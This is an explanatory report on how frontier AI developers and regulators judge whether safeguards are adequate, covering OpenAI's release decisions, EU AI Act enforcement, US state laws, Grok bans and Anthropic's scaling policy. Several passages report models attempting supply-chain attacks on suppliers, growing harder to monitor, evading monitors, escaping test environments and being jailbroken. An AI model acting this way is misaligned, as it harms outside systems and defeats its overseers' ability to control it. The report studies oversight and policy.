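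### Whether the standard was "no worse than the last model"

The three decisions suggest that OpenAI's rule was to release a model if it behaved at least as well as its predecessor. It released one model that behaved better, cancelled one that behaved worse, and released one that behaved about the same. OpenAI's explanation for releasing GPT-6 Astra despite the loss of monitorability fits this rule. The company wrote that Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to respect safety restrictions, and that the model's alignment results "make us confident in still deploying this model to the wider public".

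The rule is not a complete account, because GPT-6 Astra was worse than GPT-5.6 Sol on monitorability, and the UK institute found that it attempted supply-chain attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models. GPT-6.2 was also worse on two alignment tests. The rule fits better if it requires a new model to behave no worse overall on OpenAI's own tests after the company has applied its available fixes.

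OpenAI might instead have used an absolute standard that becomes stricter as models become more capable. GPT-5.6 Sol had serious problems with honesty and with following restrictions, but it was only at the High level. GPT-6.1 may have behaved better than Sol and still have been too unreliable for a more capable model. Jain's statement that GPT-6.1 was not reliable enough to release safely is consistent with this. Comparing GPT-6.1's scores with those of GPT-6 and GPT-5.6 Sol would show how much it had declined, but only a stated pass mark could show which standard OpenAI used.

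A relative standard is practical because OpenAI can run the same tests on two models and compare the results without estimating the probability of a catastrophe. Engineers also get a clear warning when a change makes a model less honest.

Its main weakness is that the previous model's risk may not have been acceptable. Even if it was, the same behaviour can be more dangerous in a more capable model. Let *N* be the number of tasks a model performs, *q* the share in which it seriously misbehaves, and *h* the average harm each time. The expected harm is *Nqh*. If a new model has the same *q* as the last one but people give it twice as many tasks and each failure does twice the harm, the expected harm is four times as high.

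Even a large improvement in behaviour may not be enough if the model also becomes more capable. Astra's rate of serious flags was about 0.47 times that of GPT-5.6 Sol, but it solved about 2.5 times as many of Irregular's challenges. If harm per failure rose in proportion to challenges solved, Astra's expected harm would be about 1.2 times Sol's (0.47 × 2.5). There is no reason to think harm rises in exactly this way, but the calculation shows why risk may not fall by half when the rate of misbehaviour does.

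Small declines could also accumulate. If a successor to GPT-6 Astra received 50 serious flags on the same number of tasks instead of 34, that 47% increase could still be due to chance. Two such increases in a row would bring the rate back to GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI could guard against this by using more tasks and by comparing every new model with GPT-6 Astra as well as with its immediate predecessor.

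### The promised rewrite of the framework

On 18 August, OpenAI promised to "evolve" its Preparedness Framework to bring together its safeguards for training and deployment and reflect what future models could do. The revision would be the natural place to specify whether a model's alignment must meet a fixed standard or only match its predecessor's. OpenAI still used the existing thresholds for GPT-6 Astra in September, and it seems not to have replaced the April 2025 version by early December.

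OpenAI also did not specify how much loss of monitorability it would accept. In the GPT-6 Astra system card, it wrote that it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit" without new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to unfamiliar situations. It planned to share more in the coming months. GPT-6.2 Astra was then better at evading monitors in some tests, and outsiders cannot tell how close it came to the unpublished limit.

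## How regulators make the judgment

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to ask OpenAI how much loss of monitorability it would accept, and to fine the company for a misleading answer. Most other authorities that have intervened have used laws on privacy, obscenity or exports, which nobody wrote with frontier models in mind.

### The European rules

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies that offer general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which it presumes in any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Under Article 55, the company must evaluate the model (including with adversarial tests), assess and mitigate the systemic risks, report serious incidents without undue delay, and keep the model secure. *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, a notice from the European Commission, lists the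 harms involved, such as chemical or biological incidents, cyberattack and loss of control. The Act does not define how much of this risk is too much, and a company does not need approval before releasing a model.

A Code of Practice from July 2025 fills part of the gap. It is voluntary, and a company may show in some other way that it complies with the Act, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. Meta declined to sign it in 2025. Signatories commit to setting acceptance criteria and to deciding on that basis whether to go ahead, according to the same site's *AI Act Documents*. Measure 4.1 covers how they judge the risk:

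1. For each systemic risk, the company defines measurable tiers, based at least on what the model can do. The model must not yet have reached at least one of them. If tiers do not suit the risk, the company may define other criteria.
2. The company explains how it will use the tiers to decide whether each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable, and justifies that method.
3. It applies the criteria with a safety margin, to allow for abilities that its tests missed, later improvements to the model, and safeguards that attackers get around.

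Under Measure 4.2, the company may continue developing, selling or using the model only if it has found the risks acceptable. If it has not, or can foresee that they will soon become unacceptable, it must fix this before continuing. It can add mitigations, restrict or withhold the model, or withdraw or recall one already on the market. It then assesses the risks again.

This rule covers more of the decision points than most companies' own halt clauses, but the company still chooses the criteria. It could follow Measure 4.1 without stating a probability of harm, because it can define its tiers by capability alone. The main difference from a voluntary framework is that the company must justify its choice to a regulator that can demand the evidence.

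The Code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) is firmer about the burden of proof. Signatories recognise that they will often need to adopt at least the state of the art, unless a less advanced method can "conclusively" rule out the systemic risk. If a rival already runs stronger filters at a tolerable cost, a signatory would find it hard to argue that no better mitigation was available.

The Code also allows limited use of comparison with an earlier model, the standard OpenAI seems to have used for Astra. A signatory may do without independent outside evaluators if it can show that a new model is at least as safe as a reference model and has good grounds for thinking the reference model's own risk is acceptable. The second condition addresses the main weakness of a purely relative standard, which is that the reference model may itself be too risky.

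### What the Commission can order

*EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) lists the Commission's powers in the order it would probably use them. The Commission can request documents (Article 91), demand access to a model and test it (Article 92), require the company to act (Article 93), and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Article 101). For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine is €600 million. The Commission can also fine a company for giving an incomplete answer or refusing access.

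The European Commission's *Article 93* allows the Commission to require mitigations if its evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk. A company that has signed the Code must satisfy itself that the risk is acceptable before it proceeds, but once the model is on the market, the Commission has to produce evidence that the risk is unacceptable.

Article 93 also lets the Commission restrict, withdraw or recall a model "where necessary and appropriate". It does not repeat the condition about an evaluation, so read literally it would allow a recall without one. In practice the Commission would want strong evidence, because EU law requires its measures to be proportionate and the company could challenge a recall in court. The company would probably argue that a better filter or a narrower set of users would have been enough. The Commission would then have to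 show that milder mitigations would not be enough, which is close to the claim that developers find hard to establish.

Many cases may end before the Commission requires anything. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, can first open a structured dialogue with the company. If the company offers commitments that address the risk, the Commission can make them legally binding, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes.

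### What has happened since August 2026

Fortune reported that the AI Office added 38 staff as its powers took effect. The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Borak (2026) reports in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received them. Most of these companies were not already in informal contact with the AI Office, and the Commission did not disclose whether OpenAI or Anthropic was among the recipients. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents general-purpose AI providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of systemic-risk models got additional questions about their duties under Article 55.

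On 11 September, after several incidents in which AI agents had attacked outside systems, a Commission spokesman told journalists that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases. The EU's cybersecurity agency was by then testing Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic in November for more detail on how many incidents had occurred, how they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

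By early December the Commission had not publicly ordered a mitigation, restricted a model or fined anyone under these powers. Four months is a short time for a new regulator, and a company may have agreed to unannounced changes in private talks. Still, the Commission has so far relied mostly on what companies tell it. In an open letter summarised by Uuk, several campaign groups complained that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations, and urged the Commission to move on to evaluations, removal from the market and fines.

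Accounts differ on how the Commission learned of the July incidents. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had found out about the Hugging Face breach from a company blog post (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). But Commission officials told Reuters, in a story carried by Euronext, that OpenAI and Anthropic had each informed them before the incidents became public.

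A harder problem is that the Act may not cover what happened. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported in October that the EU's investigation had raised doubts about whether the Act applies to models that escape from a testing environment. A company cannot withdraw or recall a model it never put on the market, so the Commission's strongest power would do little about a dangerous model in internal use. Signatories of the Code have promised to assess risks during development too, but that promise is voluntary.

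### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must write, publish and follow a framework that covers how they assess catastrophic risk, how they apply mitigations, and how they review whether those mitigations are adequate before deploying a model or using it extensively inside the company. The law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

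SB 53 does not forbid a developer to release a model that poses an unreasonable risk. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have forbidden this, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 also barred developers from deploying a model if that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December on condition that lawmakers amend it to resemble California's law, and the amendments removed the ban. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

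| | EU AI Act and Code | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the acceptable risk | The company, but the Commission can challenge it | The company | The company |
| Can it stop a release? | Yes, through the Commission; signatories also promise to stop themselves | Only by enforcing the company's own framework | Only by enforcing the company's own framework |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 2 to 15 days under the Code, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
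| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The duty to follow a published framework turns a company's halt clause into a legal obligation, but it may also discourage companies from writing precise frameworks. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards against misaligned behaviour that its framework required for a model at the High level in cybersecurity. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant those safeguards only for models that could also act independently over long periods. A more precise framework would have left less room for that defence.

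SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A company that believed its safeguards were failing could therefore break the law by publicly describing them as adequate, even though releasing the model would be legal.

### Safeguards that regulators found inadequate

Regulators have blocked AI products over harms they could already see. On 30 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority became the first to act against a major chatbot when it ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data. It objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data on a large scale to train its models, had not properly informed people, and did not check users' ages. OpenAI made ChatGPT unavailable in Italy. The authority then published a list of conditions, and OpenAI restored the service on 28 April after adding privacy notices, a way to object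 to the use of personal data for training, and an age check.

The clearest finding that a model's safeguards were inadequate concerned Grok, xAI's chatbot. In the weeks around New Year 2026, people used it to turn photographs of women and children into sexualised images, many of which spread on the social network X. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January 2026, Malaysia blocked it the next day, and the Philippines followed within the week.

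Indonesian officials said that Grok had no effective safeguards to stop people making pornographic images from photographs of real residents. Malaysia's communications regulator sent notices to X and xAI on 3 and 8 January, and in their replies the companies relied mainly on users to report abuse. The regulator found that this did not address risks in the tool's design, and it kept its block on Grok in place until the companies had effective technical safeguards.

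X first restricted image generation to paying subscribers. On 14 January it announced measures to stop Grok from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing. The three governments then accepted different kinds of assurance:

- The Philippines restored access on about 21 January, after xAI committed to removing the image-manipulation feature.
- Malaysia restored it on 23 January, after its regulator said that X had put the required safety measures in place.
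- Indonesia restored it conditionally on 1 February, after X sent a letter describing its measures. Officials said they would keep checking and could block Grok again.

Reuters journalists found that the safeguards were still weak. In late January, they asked the Grok chatbot for sexualised edits of photographs, telling it that the people in them had not consented. It complied with 29 of 43 requests (67%). Grok's public account on X had largely stopped producing such images, which reduced the most visible harm. But at least two governments had lifted their blocks while the underlying model would often still produce the kind of images they had objected to.

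These were all "not yet" verdicts. The regulators could name the missing safeguard, and they did not have to estimate the probability of harm because there were already victims. Britain's media regulator and the Commission also opened investigations of X in January, under laws on online platforms. Since 2 December 2026, EU law has banned AI systems that generate images of child abuse or sexually explicit material that its subject did not consent to.

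### The American order against Anthropic

The US government's June 2026 order against Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 is the closest any authority has come to stopping a model over catastrophic risk. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order.

Neither the order nor the reasons for it are public. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* concludes that the department most likely used the Export Controls Reform Act of 2018, which allows the department to tell a company privately that it needs a licence for activities that may involve weapons of mass destruction. If so, the order's legal basis was the risk of such weapons, although the reported concern was a way to make Fable 5 find software flaws.

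Anthropic later disclosed that the concern came from a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic tested eight other models, including much weaker ones, and found that all of them could write the same demonstration. This is a fairly good argument that the reported technique added little marginal risk, but it does not show that a different jailbreak would have been equally harmless.

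Anthropic also argued that if the government recalled every model with a narrow jailbreak, it would stop almost all new releases. The UK AI Security Institute's findings support this, since it had found broader jailbreaks in every system whose safeguards it tested. But because the government published no standard, outsiders can't tell whether it meant to set one that strict.

The order lasted 18 days. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless coding requests. The company also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, along with staff and computing power for joint research. Anthropic reports that government testers examined the safeguards from before and after the change and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If so, the new filter made only a modest difference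 to the overall risk, and the promises may have mattered as much. The Commerce Department confirmed that the controls had been lifted, and Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026) linked the decision to the steps Anthropic had agreed to take against cyber misuse.

A government has taken frontier models off the market because it feared severe misuse. But no authority has publicly found that a model's catastrophic risk was above a stated limit, or that no available mitigation would bring it below that limit. Anthropic wants the government to have the power to block unsafe releases, but under a law with clear and transparent procedures.

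### What government testers can do

Neither of the main government testing bodies can forbid a release. The UK AI Security Institute has no statutory powers and tests models before release because companies agree to it. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), works on a similar basis. After an adverse result, either body can tell the developer, advise other parts of government, or publish the findings.

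Developers have released models despite such results. Anthropic released Fable 5 after the British institute had made progress towards a universal jailbreak, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra although the institute had seen the model attack outside suppliers in simulations. These releases show that a developer can weigh an adverse finding against other evidence and decide for itself, though neither finding proves that the release was wrong.

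CAISI may have more influence than its formal role gives it, because it belongs to the Commerce Department, which sent the June order. A company that ignored a serious warning from CAISI would know that the same department could restrict its model. Companies therefore have a reason to fix problems, but also a reason to show CAISI's testers less, since the testers need the companies' consent for access. The Commission depends less on consent, because it can fine a company that refuses it access under Article 92.

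### The FTC and the courts

The US Federal Trade Commission confirmed in October 2026 that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible violations of consumer protection law, CBS News reported. The agency reportedly sought documents about safety incidents and safeguards. Axios later reported that the agency had demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, and that people at other AI companies had received similar demands.

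The FTC is using its general power over unfair or deceptive business practices. To show deception, it would need evidence that a company had misled customers, for example by promising protections that were not running. It would not have to decide how much catastrophic risk is acceptable. An unfairness case would come closer to that judgment, because the FTC would have to show that a practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, that consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and that the benefits do not outweigh it. The agency has not announced any findings.

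A lawsuit filed in San Francisco on 12 November goes much further. Public Citizen and three other groups are asking a court to bar five companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXSI) from building or releasing any new models, according to the Associated Press report *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026). The groups allege that the companies cannot prevent their systems from causing catastrophic harm, and they rely partly on warnings from the companies' own executives.

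Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the complaint relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets courts order a business to stop unlawful practices. As of 13 November, no court had ruled and no defendant had filed a response. A private party suing under that law must have lost money or property because of the practice, which is hard to show when the main harm lies in the future. The plaintiffs would also have to persuade a judge that no mitigation is good enough for any new model from five companies, including models nobody has yet designed or tested.

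## Guard against pressure to call safeguards adequate

The developer is nearly always the first to judge whether its safeguards are adequate, though regulators can question that judgment. The company loses time and money if its staff find the safeguards inadequate. Even honest staff can drift towards calling them adequate, because the same pressure affects how long they test, which standard they apply and who gets to object.

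### Rivals, revenue and share price

In November 2026 Anthropic gave a rough idea of how much ground a developer can lose by holding back. It postponed its next model's pretraining, the first main stage of training, by at least six weeks. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calling this "very substantial in a race" whose American leaders are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would use up nearly half of a three-month lead.

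Investors can add to the pressure. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November after a sale that raised $81 billion, the largest on record (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Shareholders expect growth, and employees who own shares gain from a successful release. But when Anthropic announced a six-week delay to its next model eleven days later, its shares rose about 7% (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). One day's trading in a new stock is weak evidence, and investors may have thought the company would lose few customers in six weeks. Withdrawing a product that customers already pay for would be a harder test of investors' support.

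### Too little time to test

A company that sets a release date before it has finished testing may shorten the tests to meet that date. Testers then find fewer problems, which can make the model look safer. If a problem takes testers 30 days to find on average, and their chance of finding it is the same each day until they do, their chance of finding it within *T* days is 1 − e^(−*T*/30). That chance is more than 99% in six months, 21% in a week and less than 10% in three days.

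The Washington Post reported in 2024 that OpenAI had squeezed its safety tests of GPT-4o into one week, and that some employees said the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. OpenAI said it had not cut corners. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that testers of newer OpenAI models sometimes had only days, compared with six months for GPT-4. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that some dangerous abilities were found only after two months. OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests more efficient. Automation could plausibly do that for tests a computer can run, but it would not help much with problems that people find only after long use. In 2026 Apollo Research had three days to test GPT-6 Astra.

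Some of the most informative tests cannot be rushed, so a company that releases models every few months makes its decisions without their results. Anthropic supported a long trial in a working laboratory to measure how much its models help with biology, but it found the results ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies end.

### The night before the Challenger launch

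The launch of the space shuttle Challenger is a well-documented case of this pressure. On 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch the next morning. The forecast was below freezing, and they feared the cold would stiffen the rubber O-rings that sealed the boosters' joints. They recommended waiting until the seals were at least 53°F (12°C), the lowest temperature of any earlier launch.

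According to the Rogers Commission, the presidential inquiry into the accident, one NASA manager said he was appalled by the advice, and another asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. Thiokol's managers asked for a private break. During the break, one of them told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then withdrew the advice over their engineers' objections. A seal failed, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board.

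Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, told the commission that they had been expected to prove beyond a shadow of a doubt that the launch was unsafe, when a readiness review normally required proof that it was safe. They could not prove it was unsafe because no shuttle had flown in such cold. Reversing the burden of proof made the missing data a reason to launch when it should have been a reason not to.

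The engineers also had better evidence than they presented. They discussed the flights with damaged seals, which had occurred in both warm and cool weather, so temperature seemed not to matter. The commission added the flights without damage. Seals were damaged on all four launches at 63°F or below, but on only three of the twenty warmer ones. If temperature made no difference, the chance of the four coldest flights all being among the seven with damage would be about 1 in 300. The commission drew its dividing line after the accident, which exaggerates the pattern somewhat, but a chart of all the flights would have helped the engineers considerably.

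The commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had changed their position at NASA's urging to accommodate a major customer. The NASA officials who made the final launch decision never heard about the original advice.

In her 1996 book *The Challenger Launch Decision*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan argues that managers broke no rules when they approved the launch and did not, as is popularly believed, knowingly gamble with the crew's lives. For years, engineers and managers had found damaged seals, explained the damage, judged the risk acceptable and flown again. Each safe return made the next such judgment easier, a process she called the normalisation of deviance. The safe returns were much weaker evidence than they seemed, since 24 flights without a disaster are compatible with a failure rate as high as 12%.

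An AI developer that compares each model only with the one before it, as OpenAI seems to have done with the Astra models, could drift in the same way. If Vaughan is right, honest staff and written procedures won't be enough to prevent it.

The comparison has limits, some of which make the AI problem harder. The Thiokol engineers could point to one part and explain how it would fail, but people who worry about a frontier model often cannot. NASA could have waited for a warmer day, while a developer may not know how long it would have to wait. A developer may also have competitors about to release models with weaker safeguards, a pressure NASA did not face. Finally, people remember Challenger because the engineers were right. Postponing a launch over a mistaken warning does not prompt an inquiry, so the case cannot show how often a developer should defer to its most worried staff.

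### How Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

A company can also change the standard its safeguards must meet. On 14 May 2025, eight days before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its ASL-3 protections, it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Meta and xAI have also removed or softened commitments. The longest argument has been about version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in which the company dropped its commitment to pause whenever it lacked adequate safeguards, in February 2026.

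Anthropic explained the change by describing what it had hoped the original policy would do. It expected capability thresholds to create agreement: when a model crossed one, Anthropic would add protections and use the evidence to persuade other companies and governments to act. It gave three reasons why this had not worked:

- The thresholds were ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests were not enough to argue that the risk was high.
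- Governments had moved slowly, and had come to care more about competitiveness and growth.
- The company might be unable to build the protections that the higher levels called for without help from others.

Anthropic wrote that it could have defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the policy's spirit. In the policy itself, Anthropic also argued that a careful developer who paused alone could leave the world less safe. It conceded that this situation "has not yet arisen".

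Williams and Freund, of the research organisation GovAI, give another reason in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger very expensive measures or a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to declare it. The ambiguity of the tests would have made it easy to avoid doing so. Anthropic resisted the incentive in 2025, when it adopted stronger protections for Opus 4 without being sure the model needed them, but those protections were affordable.

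The old promise also had an exception. In the first version, according to Williams and Freund, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version widened the exception to let Anthropic lower its protections if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent measures. Anthropic would then have to press the US government to regulate. The exception was in a footnote, and many readers took the promise to be unconditional.

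### What remains of the promise

Anthropic's two remaining promises to delay depend on evidence about its competitors. The first applies only if Anthropic has "clear evidence" that none of them will soon have a model that could dramatically speed up AI research, and it lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second applies only if Anthropic has "strong evidence" that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can argue convincingly that it has contained the risk.

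The second condition would be hard to meet. If there were four such competitors, and each independently had an 80% chance of being able to make the argument, the chance that all four could would be 41%. Anthropic would also need to know whether each could make it, though these companies keep much of their work secret. Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies, and will have to use its judgment. The promise to delay may therefore never take effect when the evidence about rivals is inconclusive.

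Anthropic's third promise is to make a significant effort to match any competitor's measure that works significantly better than Anthropic's and would cost Anthropic no more to adopt. It will not necessarily delay anything in the meantime.

### The criticism and the defence

Williams and Freund at first disliked the new policy but came to see it more favourably. They mainly object that Anthropic is now more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks. Breaking a promise to pause would have brought public scrutiny and perhaps regulation, while publishing a report that admits a high risk will probably bring less of either. They also complain that Anthropic let people believe the old commitment was binding, and they worry that other companies will copy the weaker promise without the new reports. They add that if the problem is that no company can safely act alone, Anthropic should campaign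 harder for regulation.

They defend the change by arguing that Anthropic had only three options. It could keep the promise and pause, which in its view would mean losing its place at the frontier. It could keep the promise and use the exception, which would reward it for arguing that its contribution to the risk was small. Or it could drop the promise and explain why. They prefer the third, partly because they had always doubted that Anthropic would pause. They also point out that Anthropic did not lower any existing protection.

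Honesty about the old promise was a good reason to move the exception out of the footnote, but a weaker reason to change the default. Anthropic could have kept the pause as its normal response and required its board to vote publicly to override it, so that the company would have had to justify going ahead. Under the new policy, somebody has to establish facts about Anthropic's competitors before the company is obliged to stop. Williams and Freund themselves suggest that Anthropic could, without giving up much, have promised to get its board's approval before deploying models above a certain capability.

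The delay in November 2026 complicates the criticism. Anthropic delayed alone, although neither of the remaining promises appears to have required it and no security incident had prompted it. It also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and began moving more than 100 others, according to Nolan. The company was evidently willing to accept a short delay without a rule requiring it. Amodei said the delay could continue "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January", Johnson (2026) reported in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*. He did not specify what would satisfy the company.

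Amodei (2026) announced the delay in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, where he called pausing AI development as a whole "both infeasible and undesirable". He added that if Anthropic ever stopped believing that it could build AI safely, "we would stop". This promise is broader than the two in the policy, but it depends entirely on what Anthropic's leaders believe.

### Exceptions in other frameworks

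OpenAI's 2025 framework also allows the company to lower its own requirements in an area if another developer releases a High or Critical model there without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. OpenAI does not appear to have used this exception.

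These conditions are stricter than those in Anthropic's old footnote, but the last one could still allow weak safeguards. If one careless company releases a model with almost no safeguards, OpenAI could meet that condition with safeguards that are only slightly better. A third company with the same rule could then lower its safeguards to just above OpenAI's level. The condition about overall risk is meant to prevent this, but OpenAI itself would judge whether that condition is met.

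Other exceptions are less explicit. Google's 2025 framework said that one developer's security measures are worth much less if the rest of the field does not adopt them. Meta's old framework applied only to models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so a rival's release could exempt a Meta model without anyone invoking an exception. None of the companies adopted anything as candid as METR's 2023 proposal, which would have required a developer that continued because of dangerous rivals to admit that its work was no longer safe.

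### Whether stopping alone makes the world less safe

A developer that stops makes the world less safe only if stopping raises the risk from its rivals' work by more than it lowers the risk from its own.

Suppose a careful developer's work adds a 1% chance of catastrophe and its rivals together add 10%. If the developer halts, it makes matters worse if the rivals' risk then rises above 11%. That could happen if customers and researchers moved to less careful companies, or if the developer lost its influence over industry standards. But if the developer's own work also adds 10%, the rivals' risk would have to more than double. The argument against stopping alone is therefore strongest when the developer's own risk is small, in which case a promise to pause would not apply anyway, and weakest when its safeguards have failed.

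If a leading developer slowed down, the risk from its rivals could also fall. Amodei acknowledges that being ahead "also accelerates the field", so slowing down might ease the pressure on everyone else. Williams and Freund think a pause would have been a credible sign that Anthropic took the danger seriously, and might have prompted governments to act. Nobody has measured either effect.

The length of the halt also matters, because the prediction that a careful developer will lose its influence is much more plausible for a halt of two years than for one of six weeks. A developer can hold back one model while it continues to sell older ones and do safety research on them. OpenAI paused training twice in 2026 and remained one of the leading developers, although it said the September pause had a "real competitive cost" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI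 can get*).

Amodei argues against stopping altogether mainly because authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first. Lifland (2026) draws a different conclusion from the same rivalry in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. He believes that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, so slowing down in one country will not be enough. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to gain time and show China that the United States is serious, then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If that failed, he would resume as slowly as the United States could without losing.

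Even a developer that goes ahead because of its rivals can say so openly, and can still report that its own protections fell short.

### Pressures towards caution

Liability also gives companies a reason to hold models back, because a company that fails to take reasonable care may have to pay for the harm it causes. Amodei wants to keep that liability in full, even for companies that comply with AI safety laws. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees but argues that liability is not enough by itself, partly because a company cannot pay more than it has. If a disaster would cost $5 trillion and the company is worth $500 billion, the threat of a lawsuit makes it account for at most a tenth of the harm.

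Reputation affects hiring. Amodei asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says that rivals almost always become more interested in the practice once a few recruits have done so. This is his own account, and Mowshowitz suspects that some recruits say what they think Anthropic wants to hear. Outsiders can also put pressure on a company's reputation. Days before Anthropic's stock market debut, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab, and more than 100 people protested at Anthropic's headquarters on the day of the debut.

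Calling a model too dangerous can be good publicity. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, a text generator, because it feared misuse, and critics accused it of hype. OpenAI released the full model that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. Sceptics reacted similarly to the announcements of November 2026. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) compared one of them to a satirical headline, since Altman runs one of the companies setting the pace. Such suspicion is reasonable when a company warns of danger without giving up anything or publishing evidence, but less convincing when the company loses sales or outsiders can check the tests.

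Too much caution also harms people. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If a model would bring forward treatments that save 10,000 lives a year, delaying it by six weeks would lead to about 1,150 deaths. In terms of lives alone, the delay is worthwhile if it reduces the chance of a disaster that kills 10 million people by more than about 1 in 8,700. A developer might well expect six weeks of security work to reduce the risk by that much, but it should still take the deaths from delay into account.

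### Who can overrule whom

Most of the checks inside and around the companies provide advice or information. Few give anyone the power to stop a release.

| Check | Power over the decision | Publicly known effect |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Advises; the company's leaders decide | No known case of the leaders rejecting its advice |
| OpenAI's board and safety committee | Can reverse the leaders' decision or halt a release | No known case |
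| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer | Decides together with the chief executive | No known disagreement |
| Anthropic's board and Long-Term Benefit Trust | Must approve a risk report that leans heavily on marginal risk; otherwise learn of the decision afterwards | No known refusal |
| Outside reviewers | None | Developers have repaired safeguards; no known case of a review alone stopping a release |
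| Staff who raise concerns | None | OpenAI dropped GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised concerns |
| Criteria fixed in advance | Bind the company until it rewrites them | Anthropic developed its filters to meet its own policy |

OpenAI's safety committee has the strongest formal power in the table. When OpenAI restructured in 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware secured commitments that the company's nonprofit parent would keep control over safety and security. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) argues that the nonprofit must now answer for how it handled the Hugging Face breach, including how quickly OpenAI resumed training and testing the models involved. OpenAI has not shown publicly that the committee changed any of those decisions.

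Overseers who use their formal power may also have to back down. OpenAI's board removed Altman in November 2023 and reinstated him five days later, after nearly all the staff threatened to leave. The dispute was not about one model's safeguards, but any board that wants to stop a popular launch has to consider whether staff and investors will accept the decision.

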